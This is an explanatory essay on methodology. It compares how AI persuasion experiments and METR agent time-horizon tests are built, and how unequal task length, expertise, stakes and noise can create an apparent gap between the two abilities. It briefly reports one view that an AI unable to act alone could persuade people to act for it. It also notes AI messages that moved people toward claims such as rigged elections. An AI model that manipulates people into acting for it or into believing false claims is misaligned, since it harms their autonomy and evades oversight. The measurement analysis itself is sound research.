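# Comparing AI persuasion and AI agency under matched conditions

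## The apparent gap between AI persuasion and AI agency

AI persuasion is the use of an AI system to change what a person believes or does, usually through written conversation. AI agency here means an AI system's ability to complete multi-step tasks without help, through actions such as running code or using a computer. It does not imply will or consciousness. Researchers test both abilities by comparing AI systems with people. A common claim about the results is that AI can persuade people more reliably than it can complete long tasks alone.

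A much-quoted origin of the claim is a social media post of October 25, 2023 by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who expected AI to achieve "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*). *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a version about agency, in which an AI that cannot yet act in the world by itself could convince people to act for it, so persuasion would arrive first and make up for the missing ability.

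Altman's sentence is less precise than the claim that developed from it. General intelligence covers much more than agency, and "superhuman" could mean better than the average survey-taker or better than a champion debater, which are very different standards.

His post was also more a forecast than a reading of the data. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) survey earlier work and report that early AI systems were on average no more persuasive than people. The part of his claim about agents was easier to believe at the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) read through 31 failed attempts by a November 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. In 12 of them the agent kept repeating an action that had already failed, and in 8 it gave up too early.

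### How a persuasion experiment works

The first study by Hackenburg and colleagues follows the usual pattern. Each persuadee (the person whose views or actions the persuader tries to change) rated their agreement with a UK policy stance on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned the persuadee to an AI or human persuader for a text conversation of 2 to 10 turns. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Afterwards, the persuadee rated the stance again.

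Ratings can change between the two measurements for reasons unrelated to the persuader. People reconsider, or they guess what the researchers hope to see. Researchers can subtract this change by using a control group, whose members are randomly assigned in the same draw as the persuadees and go through the same steps without the persuasion. In this study, the control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral, non-political topic. A persuader's effect is the difference between the persuadees' average rating after the chat and the control group's, adjusted for each person's starting rating.

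Hackenburg and colleagues state that effect in percentage points, each of which is one hundredth of the whole scale. A persuadee who goes from 40 to 50 has moved ten percentage points, which is a 25 percent increase. The study's human persuaders, who were ordinary crowd workers, moved ratings by 4.7 percentage points relative to the control group.

Other researchers report effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual answers spread around their average. If ratings of a stance have a standard deviation of 25 points, a persuader who shifts them by 5 points has an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Reporting effects this way lets reviewers pool studies that used different scales. It also makes the same 5-point shift twice as large an effect in a group whose opinions vary half as widely.

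Estimates of persuasion also depend on whom they count. The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect of being assigned to a treatment, including on people who never received it. Hackenburg and colleagues excluded persuadees who dropped out before the conversation began or failed an engagement check, so their figures cover only people who took part in a chat. In an election campaign, most people ignore the message. Tadepalli cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections in which 1.7% of targeted voters answered an AI chatbot. If the chatbot had moved those voters by 10 percentage points and no one else, the intention-to-treat effect would have been 0.17 points.

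### How an agent test works

The best-known agent tests come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Each task has a fixed goal and a pass mark that a program can check. A one-hour task, for example, is to write a script that converts data files to a new format, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

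People called baseliners also do most of the tasks, so that researchers can compare the AI's results with human ones. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its baseliners are skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours average to two hours. An AI agent then attempts each task, typically six to eight times, and each attempt passes or fails.

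Agents pass fewer tasks as the tasks get longer. The time horizon reduces that decline to one number: the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which an AI succeeds half the time. Kwa and colleagues estimate it by fitting a curve:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the probability that the agent passes a task, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the agent's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half. The same curve also gives the task lengths for other success rates. For the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the task length at which an agent passed 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the length at which it passed half the time.

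A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, as is often assumed. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always passed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

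The problem of whom to count also arises here. The human time is based only on successful attempts, while the AI's success rate also counts failed ones. METR (2026) defends leaving out failed human attempts by saying that baseliners often failed for irrelevant reasons. However, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for those attempts made AI time horizons 28–47% longer.

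### What the set-ups alone could produce

The two kinds of test differ in nearly everything except the presence of an AI.

| | Usual persuasion experiment | Usual agent test |
|---|---|---|
| Length | One chat, with a median of 14 minutes in Hackenburg and colleagues | Up to 30 hours of skilled human work in Kwa and colleagues, with the longer tasks separating strong agents from weak ones |
| Expertise of the human comparison group | Crowd workers with no training in persuasion | Professionals with about five years of experience |
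| Stakes | About £12 an hour and a possible £10 bonus for the persuader; the persuadee loses nothing by changing a rating | Contract pay for the baseliner; no client depends on the result |

Task length alone could create a gap, even without the factors in the other two rows. Suppose an AI has a time horizon of two hours. By the ratio that Kwa and colleagues found, it passes 80% of tasks that are 20 to 30 minutes long, and it should do at least as well at 14 minutes, the length of a persuasion chat. On eight-hour tasks, the same curve gives it a pass rate of 20 to 25%. The same AI would therefore look strong to a researcher who tested it only at the length of a persuasion chat and weak to one who used only eight-hour tasks.

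The choice of people to compare with AI has a similar effect. Before their first study, Hackenburg and colleagues held a persuasion tournament among 1,154 crowd workers and invited roughly the top tenth to compete with AI. AI led ordinary crowd workers by 8.2 percentage points and the tournament's best by 5.6, so picking better amateurs cut its lead by almost a third. On the agent side, Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software problems to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintain that code. The maintainers' edge may owe more to familiarity than to skill, but either way, a repair rated as a five-hour task using the contractors' times would be rated at between 17 minutes and an hour using the maintainers'.

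The effect of stakes on the gap is harder to guess. A persuadee in a survey has no reason to resist a good argument, and Tadepalli suspects that people who volunteer for such chats do not hold their beliefs very strongly. That would make every persuader, human or AI, look more effective. An agent test has no persuadee, so low stakes there mainly affect how hard the baseliner tries.

A careless comparison can also pair a laboratory result in one domain with a real-world result in the other. Both abilities look weaker outside the laboratory. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, accepts the experimental results but places real-world AI persuasion somewhere between the median person and the median professional, a judgment based more on an overall impression of real-world effects than on experiments. For agents, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in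 AI are Wrong*, found that time horizons at 80% success extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times longer than those on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times longer than those on Google's. Some of that difference may come from the extrapolation itself. Still, comparing laboratory persuasion with workplace agency will show a gap in favour of persuasion, and the opposite pairing could just as easily produce one in favour of agency.

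### The comparison that remains open

AI persuasion and AI agency have both advanced since 2023. AI has beaten professional persuaders in single text chats, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents now carry out some well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim that agents cannot do long tasks is therefore out of date.

Even specialists have underestimated AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published forecasts for the year on January 14 and by March 5 found the software engineering forecasts much too conservative. So the open question is whether AI's lead over people of a given skill level, with equal working time and stakes, is larger in persuasion than in agent work.

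Studies of AI persuasion and AI agency can be classified by length, expertise and stakes. Persuasion studies are mostly short and mostly use amateurs, while agent tests cover many lengths but use professionals. Two of the combinations needed for a fair comparison have rarely been tested.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not test a long persuasion campaign against professionals, in which a persuader contacts the same people repeatedly over days, weeks or months. They recruited professionals, but each attempt at persuasion was a single sitting. Many persuadees came back for further sessions, but on a different issue each time within a study. The researchers list repeated conversations and higher stakes as subjects for future work. The most a persuadee could give away in their donation study was £1.

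The other is the short agent task against novices, people with no relevant training. METR has many short tasks, including 66 that take one to 30 seconds, but its baseliners for these are also skilled. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A typical crowd worker, the usual human rival in a persuasion experiment, would probably not finish it in nine minutes or at all, so the AI's advantage would look enormous.

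Time horizons alone cannot fill this cell. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, a range that includes the 14-minute chat. To fill it, researchers would have to give novices and agents the same short tasks and compare how often each group passes.

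## What a matched comparison measures

Filling those cells would still leave the results in different units: rating points for persuasion and pass rates for agent tasks. A comparison needs one score that works for both. A simple choice is the chance that the AI beats a baseliner whom the researchers draw at random from a stated group. Call this chance the AI's human-relative advantage and write it as

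*A*(*d*, *l*, *e*, *s*)

where *d* is the domain (persuasion or agency), *l* is the length of the task, *e* is the expertise of the baseliners and *s* is the stakes. A value of 0.5 puts the AI level with the group, and 0.8 means that it wins four times out of five.

The winner in persuasion is whoever moves the persuadee further, and the winner in an agent task is whoever passes when the other fails. Pass-or-fail tasks produce many ties, and each tie can count as half a win. The advantage is then 0.5 plus half the difference between the two pass rates, so an agent that passes 70% of tasks scores 0.6 against baseliners who pass 50%.

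The gap is the difference between the two advantages under the same conditions:

*G*(*l*, *e*, *s*) = *A*(persuasion, *l*, *e*, *s*) − *A*(agency, *l*, *e*, *s*)

A matched cell is a combination of length, expertise and stakes that applies equally to both domains. A positive gap means that the AI's lead over people is larger in persuasion than in agency. This could be because the AI persuades well or because people persuade badly, and the gap alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

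A fair test must match conditions both within each domain and between domains. Within a domain, the AI and the human baseliner should get the same instructions, tools and time. METR generally does this for agent tasks, but it has no persuasion tasks of equal length to compare them with.

### Splitting the unmatched gap

The following advantages are invented, to show what matching could do to an apparent gap.

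| | Short task, novices, low stakes | Long task, professionals, high stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Agency | 0.85 | 0.40 |

The usual comparison takes persuasion from the left column and agency from the right, which gives a difference of 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 in favor of persuasion. Nearly all of that difference comes from the settings, because persuasion minus agency is only −0.05 within the left column and +0.05 within the right.

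An analyst can divide the 0.40 exactly into a domain part and a settings part by changing one thing at a time. With the short, easy cell as the reference for the domains, the division is

0.40 = (0.80 − 0.85) + (0.85 − 0.40) = −0.05 + 0.45

With the long, hard cell as the reference, it is

0.40 = (0.45 − 0.40) + (0.80 − 0.45) = 0.05 + 0.35

The domain part, listed first in both lines, changes sign between them because harder settings reduce the AI's performance by 0.45 in agency but only 0.35 in persuasion. If the two reductions were equal, the two divisions would agree.

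Economists know this problem from the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which they often use to break down wage gaps between men and women. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of reference group can reverse a conclusion in real data. In one group of intensive care patients, men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than women's. With women as the reference, differences in the patients' condition at admission added 2.1 points to men's death rate. With men as the reference, the same differences lowered it by 0.7 points, although that figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

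Quintero and colleagues repeated the exercise on 139 subsets of the patient data. At least one part changed sign in 27 subsets with ordinary linear regression and in 76 with a more flexible AI model. Most of those reversals could have been noise, since only 2 of the 27 and 19 of the 76 were statistically significant at the 5% level. They still advise analysts always to report both directions and warn against simply averaging them. In the invented example, the average domain part would be zero, which would hide that the AI's stronger domain changes with the conditions.

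Another option is to report the 0.10 difference between the two divisions as a separate term. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) supports this with the example of instant coffee. Making a cup takes both powder and water, so it makes little sense to credit the pleasure of drinking it to only one of them. The extra term shows the joint effect, but it does not show which domain is ahead, because the domain part is still −0.05 in one cell and +0.05 in the other.

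The settings part also combines the effects of length, expertise and stakes. To separate them, researchers would need cells in which only one or two of the three have changed. Two levels of each setting make eight cells per domain, and an analyst can change the three settings in six different orders to get from the easiest cell to the hardest. The order may affect the share attributed to each setting. The share attributed to stakes, for example, may depend on whether the stakes rise before or after the task gets longer.

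### How noise changes the score

The chance of beating a random baseliner depends heavily on how many trials go into each comparison. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI moves persuadees 5 points further than the average human persuader does. The result of any one conversation varies by 20 points (one standard deviation) because persuadees differ and their ratings are unsteady. The persuaders' own long-run averages vary by only 1 point. If each side's score is its average over *n* conversations, the AI's advantage is

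*A* = Φ(5 / √(1² + 2 × 20² / *n*))

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The 20 appears twice because luck affects both the AI and its human rival.

| Conversations per side | Chance that the AI comes out ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57% |
| 10 | 71% |
| 100 | 95% |
| Long-run average | Nearly 100% |

All four rows describe the same AI. A researcher who used single conversations could report that it barely beats people, and one who used long-run averages could report that it beats practically everyone.

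This would distort the gap if one domain were noisier than the other. Suppose the AI also leads by 5 points on an agent task marked out of 100, and baseliners' long-run averages again vary by 1 point, but luck adds only 2 points of noise to each attempt. The AI would then win 95% of single pairings. Its 57% in persuasion minus this 95% gives a gap of −0.38, although its lead over people is equally large in both domains.

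Agents' results on real tests seem fairly steady from one attempt to the next. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data and found that in 83% of cases, an AI either passed all its attempts at a task or failed them all. If the attempts had been independent, with the success rates that the usual curve predicts, the figure would have been about 60%. Running the same agent on the same task many more times therefore adds little information, and adding new tasks is a better use of the effort.

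Researchers can check whether their scores are equally dependable by calculating reliability, the share of the variation in measured scores that comes from real differences among performers. In the invented example, a persuader would need 1,600 conversations to reach a reliability of 0.8, while a baseliner on the agent task would need 16 attempts. At 14 minutes each, the conversations would take more than nine 40-hour weeks. It is more practical to give many persuaders a moderate number of conversations each, estimate how much of the spread in their averages is noise, and remove it. Researchers can then compare long-run averages in both domains, or single attempts in both, but should not mix the two.

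A percentile within a named population is an easy way to report the result. "Above 90% of professional fundraisers" is more informative than "better than experts", provided that the percentile refers to long-run averages in both domains. But percentiles can't show how far an AI exceeds the best people in the population. An AI that beats every novice at both persuasion and agent work has a gap of zero, even if it wins narrowly in one and overwhelmingly in the other. This could easily happen on short tasks, so the original results, in rating points and pass rates, should appear beside the percentile.

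Time horizons would not solve the problem, because persuasion has no established equivalent and equal multiples of a time horizon are not equal gains in ability. According to Nguyen and Fithian, going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### Why equal conditions matter

Psychologists faced a similar problem long before they compared people with AI. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses their distinction between performance, what a creature or machine does in a test, and competence, the underlying knowledge or capacity. Babies, for example, look longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect things to fall. But their hands are clumsy, so they still drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity.

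Unequal conditions can hide similarities between people and machines. Image-recognition programs have made the seemingly bizarre mistake of labelling patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. But the programs had to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person could have said "grey bars on a swirling background". When Zhou and Firestone asked people to choose from the programs' labels, people agreed with the programs more often than chance.

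Giving language models the same instructions as people changed the result of one grammar test. Dentella and colleagues had asked models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct. They concluded that the models could not tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones and were biased towards answering yes. But the models could answer in any words, while the human participants had to press one of two keys. In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) gave four OpenAI models the exact prompt that people had seen. The bias disappeared in three of them, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the people.

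Even with equal instructions, the two older models still performed near chance. The human score also depended on a debatable answer key. Sentences such as "Gary still perhaps drives to work" were counted as ungrammatical, but 43% of participants disagreed. Some of the people's "errors" may have been reasonable judgments about English.

Changing the conditions for people can matter just as much. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested people and 20 AI models on 960 questions about images. People who saw an image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question got 67% right, and 13 of the models beat them. People who read the question first and looked for as long as they wanted got 81% right, and only six models beat them, although the models' answers were the same in both comparisons.

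Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, complains that critics examine AI results sceptically but rarely question how the human participants were chosen and scored. One danger is what Buckner calls anthropofabulation, judging a machine against an inflated idea of human ability. Agent tests risk this when they leave professionals' failed attempts out of the human completion times. Persuasion tests run the opposite risk when they compare AI only with crowd workers, who may make an ordinary AI look exceptional.

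Readers can catch such problems only if researchers describe their baseliners, and many do not. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports that introduced tests of image understanding. Of these, 52 gave no human result, and only one stated a time limit for its human participants. Kang and colleagues note that the studies may still have been careful, but readers cannot tell from the reports.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether AI could help people misuse chemistry or biology. Its rules for human baselines would also suit tests of persuasion and agency. A report should describe the participants and how the researchers recruited them, give statistics on their performance, explain how their test differed from the AI's, and say how the researchers got them to perform well. If a human baseline is not feasible, the report should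 explain why and offer another point of comparison.

*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) recommends using the same material for people and machines, deciding in advance what level of expertise to study, and reporting how much the people's results vary. A study of the gap would have to do this for each domain. It should also state the time budget, the stakes and the number of trials behind each person's score, because a difference in any of them could produce a gap by itself.

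### What matching can remove

Equal conditions can also remove what makes a task hard in practice. A 14-minute agent task does not require a plan that holds up over a working week. A persuasion test in which the AI must write at human speed removes its speed advantage, which might matter more in a real campaign than the quality of any single message. Similarly, Cowley and colleagues argue that researchers, who usually try to keep fatigue out of a test, should leave it in if they want to know whether a machine can outperform people at exhausting work.

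Some conditions cannot be made equal in any useful sense. Firestone notes that psychologists reward rats with water, children with stickers and adults with money, because the same reward would not motivate all three equally. A cash bonus for winning an argument has no obvious equivalent for an AI.

Identical instructions can place different demands on people and machines. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a dispute over letter puzzles, in which the solver must work out how one string of letters changed and apply the same change to another. One group found that language models did as well as the average person or better. Another found that the models' scores fell when the puzzles used a shuffled alphabet, and took this as evidence that they lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. The first group replied that the shuffled version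 required counting, which those models did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. People could look back at the alphabet on the page.

Whether to allow the tool depends on what the researchers want to know. Allowing it makes the test closer to how people use AI agents, which can usually run code, while excluding it shows what the language model can do alone. Researchers face the same choice with human baseliners. Kang and colleagues did not let people zoom in on images, and on one set of questions about small details, even those with unlimited time got only 61% right. The published human score for that set, from a test with a different format, was 99%.

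These are good reasons not to rely on one matched cell, but they do not justify going back to unmatched comparisons. Researchers can estimate the effect of a disputed condition by running the test both ways. If an AI tries to persuade people at human typing speed in one cell and at its own speed in another, with everything else equal, the difference between the results estimates the effect of speed. The same method works for code tools, extra time or a larger reward.

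Results from several cells may not give a single answer. If the gap has the same sign in all of them, persuasion or agency is ahead under every condition the researchers tested. If the sign changes, as in the invented example, any overall figure depends on how much weight each cell gets. An election regulator might give most weight to long campaigns, while a company using an AI for customer chats might care mainly about short conversations. The two could reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same measurements.

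## Choosing people of equal expertise in both domains

Researchers can give a persuader and a programmer the same hour to work, but they have no common unit for measuring expertise. To match the two groups, they must decide which persuaders and programmers count as equally expert. They could start with three levels: novices, working professionals, and elite performers who rank among the best by an outside record, such as a championship.

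Even at the novice level, expertise is unequal across the two domains, because everyone practises persuasion. An adult who has never studied it has still spent decades asking for favours and arguing with relatives, but may never have written a line of code. If "novice" means someone without practice, no adult is a novice at persuasion. If it means a typical adult, the same crowd workers can serve in both domains, but they will have far more practice at persuasion than at coding.

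Researchers could reduce the imbalance by choosing agent tasks that ordinary people also practise, such as comparing prices on several websites. Kwa and colleagues' tasks already include looking up simple facts on Wikipedia, which takes about a minute. However, results from such everyday tasks might not hold for software engineering, the source of most of the time horizon evidence.

### What could make two professionals equal

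Years of practice are hard to compare across the two domains. METR's baseliners had about five years of relevant experience, and the debaters whom Hackenburg and colleagues recruited had competed for 8.9 years on average. But a programmer often finds out within seconds whether code runs, while a persuader may never learn whether a listener's opinion changed. A programmer could therefore easily learn more in five years than a persuader does in nine.

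Credentials can be just as misleading. Most of METR's baseliners attended one of the world's top 100 universities, which suggests general ability but not necessarily speed at fixing code. Debaters win titles by impressing judges, but the same skills may not persuade a survey-taker who has an opinion about UK policy.

Pay is an even worse measure of expertise. The canvassers in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments earned £140 an hour and the debaters £30, yet the debaters' average effect was larger. Pay also changes what a person gains from the work, so using it to define expertise would make the effects of expertise hard to separate from those of stakes.

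Matching people by their rank within an occupation is more promising. Researchers could compare AI with the top tenth of working fundraisers and the top tenth of working programmers. Equal ranks may not mean equal talent, because some occupations admit almost anyone and others reject most applicants. But a rank at least has a clear meaning, provided someone has measured how well people in the occupation perform.

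The most direct way to choose people of equal expertise in both domains is to hold a qualifying round on the same kind of task as the main test. The main test needs new tasks, because some people qualify partly by luck. Hackenburg and colleagues did this for crowd workers, but not for their professionals.

### How much expertise changed persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 295 human persuaders, 6,923 persuadees and 18,978 conversations. Studies 1 and 3 compared how far AI and different kinds of people could change opinions. The AI persuaders were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, instructed to persuade by providing information.

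The researchers did not tell persuadees whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The two sides took strict turns. People could not paste in text, which kept out AI-written messages and also prepared answers that a professional might normally use. The debaters had chosen the ten policy stances by voting for the ones they expected to argue best, and every other group had to use the same list.

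| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Crowd workers selected by tournament | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |

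All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, but they did no better than the selected crowd workers. The 95% confidence intervals for the canvassers (5.4 to 8.5 points), selected crowd workers (5.8 to 8.7) and debaters (6.8 to 9.7) overlap so much that the order of these three groups is uncertain.

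The table also can't show how much of each difference is due to skill. The selected crowd workers had won places in a tournament, but they also had more practice and higher pay than the random ones, and a chance at a £1,000 prize. The debaters had paid research time, a say in the topics and three times as much notice as the canvassers. A fairer comparison would give every group the same preparation, or test each group both with and without it.

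In Study 2, Hackenburg and colleagues tested the effect of extra training on 43 of the debaters, who returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could read the instructions given to the AI that had beaten them and practise against it. The tool also showed how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the persuadee, and what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations.

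The debaters' messages became 19% longer, and the number of factual claims in each conversation rose by 54%. Their effect was 9.7 points, the highest of any human group. But in a direct comparison with their earlier performance, the improvement was only 1.0 point, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so it could be chance. Measured within each study, AI's lead fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after it. (The 4.6 in the table comes from an analysis that pools three studies.)

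Individual persuaders within a group also differed little, with a standard deviation in their effects of about 0.7 points after removing noise. The highest individual estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, which was 4.0 points below the AI average. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a less than 0.1% chance that a new persuader from any of the groups in Studies 1 and 2 would exceed AI. AI's human-relative advantage in long-run averages was therefore above 0.999 against both crowd workers and champion debaters.

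The standard deviation of 0.7 points is a rough estimate. Random crowd workers held about eight conversations each and debaters about 18, which is little data for telling individuals apart. For the debaters, the statistical model gave an implausible standard deviation of exactly zero, and the researchers used the figure for all groups combined instead. But only a large error would change the conclusion. For even one debater in 20 to exceed AI, the standard deviation would have to be more than 3.5 points, about five times the estimate.

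A more serious doubt is whether these were the right experts. Hackenburg and colleagues note that salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better, and that all the persuaders were strangers to the people they tried to persuade. Text may also have suited some groups more than others. Canvassers usually talk to people, while competitive debaters train to produce many facts quickly. Across the human and AI groups in Studies 1 and 2, the average number of factual claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Professionals who are good at putting people at ease would have had little chance to use that skill.

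### Professionals outside their usual conditions

An earlier test of professionals had a similar problem. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4 with eight US political consultants. The consultants wrote 18 messages of under 200 words for and against three statements, about vaccine mandates, rigged elections and the deportation of immigrants. Then 4,955 people rated their agreement with the statements, most after reading messages by GPT-4 or a consultant.

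With plain instructions, GPT-4 beat the consultants by 3.0 points on messages supporting the statements and 2.4 points on messages opposing them. Nearly all of its lead came from right-leaning messages, such as those claiming that US elections are rigged, where it led by 3.4 to 6.3 points depending on the issue. On left-leaning messages, the differences were at most 1.5 points and could all be due to chance.

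All eight consultants were Democrats. Their right-leaning messages were as long as their left-leaning ones, so they don't seem to have put in less effort, but they may simply be worse at arguing for things they don't believe. If so, they were less skilled at the task for half of the test. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues add that consultants may rarely write messages of this length and often work in groups for weeks. The results are better evidence about consultants working alone in an unfamiliar format than about what a consulting firm can do.

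One way to avoid this problem is to test AI against finished professional work. In two survey experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that seven recent AI models were on average more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. An advertisement is a fairer sample of what campaigns produce, but it is weak evidence of any one person's skill, and its makers may have had far more time and money than the AI. The equivalent test of agency would compare an agent's program with one that a company already sells.

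### Who METR's professionals are

For the human completion times in Kwa and colleagues' dataset, METR's own employees did the tasks that last less than a minute, and outside contractors did the longer ones. A time horizon curve that covers both sets of tasks is therefore based on different groups of people at different task lengths.

The contractors earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other baseliners. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, such as using forbidden AI tools. METR allowed AI tools on one set of eight-hour research tasks, so the human scores there may overstate what a professional can do unaided. Conversely, a programmer who works with AI every day may perform well below their usual level without it.

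Kwa and colleagues think their baseliners are much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make the human times too short. But the baseliners also know less about each task than an employee would, which makes the times too long. In recordings of 50 attempts, they spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things such as how to set up a network connection. Overall, METR expects that its times probably overstate how long an expert would take.

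For the longest tasks, the level of expertise is partly a guess. METR (2026) reports that only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, while the rest had estimates.

Persuasion and agency studies also treat human failures differently. Hackenburg and colleagues average over all of a persuader's analysed conversations, including those in which the persuadee's view did not change at all. METR's human times exclude failed attempts, and only 286 of 558 attempts at Kwa and colleagues' longer tasks succeeded. The AI is therefore compared with a typical conversation in persuasion but with a successful attempt in agency. This makes human professionals look better in agency, which shifts the apparent gap between AI persuasion and AI agency in favour of persuasion.

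The size of this bias is hard to determine, because the contractors could sometimes earn more by giving up early and starting another task. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours for the baseliners, who were paid for up to eight hours per task, but they consider that figure artificially low. ErnestScribbler's correction for failed attempts has the same weakness.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest task at which an AI is still more reliable than the human baseliners, which is closer to human-relative advantage. This task length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the usual time horizon over the same period. The faster growth may be real, but a pay scheme that encouraged people to give up on long tasks would also make it easier for AI to overtake them on those tasks.

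### Converting contractor time to maintainer time

The largest difference between groups of programmers comes from very little data. Kwa and colleagues took five real issues from one of METR's software projects and split one in two, which made six repairs. For four of the six, they had times from both a maintainer of the code and an outside contractor.

| Repair | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time | Contractor's result |
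|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min | Fully acceptable |
| One half of the split issue | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min | Fully acceptable, on a slightly different version |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 min | Acceptable with small flaws |
| Correct the weights in a statistical method | 20 min | 113 min | 6 | 93 min | Needed changes first |

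The lowest ratio comes from the repair that the contractor had not quite finished, so its true ratio is probably higher. Three of the maintainers' times are five minutes, so an error of a minute or two would change those ratios a lot.

If Kwa and colleagues' finding that contractors take 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers holds for longer work, a time horizon of 10 hours in contractor time is about 33 minutes to two hours in maintainer time.

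But the contractors may instead have needed a little over an hour to learn their way around the project, and then worked about as fast as the maintainers. This explanation fits the four repairs at least as well, because the contractors took between 64 and 93 minutes longer than the maintainers on every repair, including the one that took a maintainer four times as long as the others. If it is right, a task that takes a contractor 10 hours would take a maintainer about eight and a half to nine hours, and expertise would make little difference on long tasks.

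One half of the split issue took a maintainer 235 minutes. A contractor's time on the same repair could have helped distinguish these explanations, but Kwa and colleagues have none. If contractors take a fixed multiple of a maintainer's time, the repair would take them 20 to 70 hours. If they instead need a fixed amount of extra time to learn the code, it would take about five to five and a half hours. The actual time may fall between these estimates, since a larger job can require more knowledge of the code. Until someone tests contractors and maintainers on long repairs, the range of 33 minutes to two hours is a calculation based on an assumption.

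The converted figure is also on a different scale from METR's usual human times. Fithian's finding that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI applies to those usual times. A 30-minute job for a maintainer may take a contractor a day, so it could be much harder for an AI than METR's 30-minute tasks. Kwa and colleagues tried AI models from 2024 on these repairs, and the models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. In about 30 attempts, no model fully completed the task of adding comments to ten files.

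Human completion times also vary for reasons other than familiarity with the code. ErnestScribbler calculated that if METR's human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one baseliner typically differs from another, time horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 10-hour time horizon could then be anything from about 4 hours 20 minutes to 23 hours. The estimated speed of AI progress was much steadier, with the doubling time of time horizons changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

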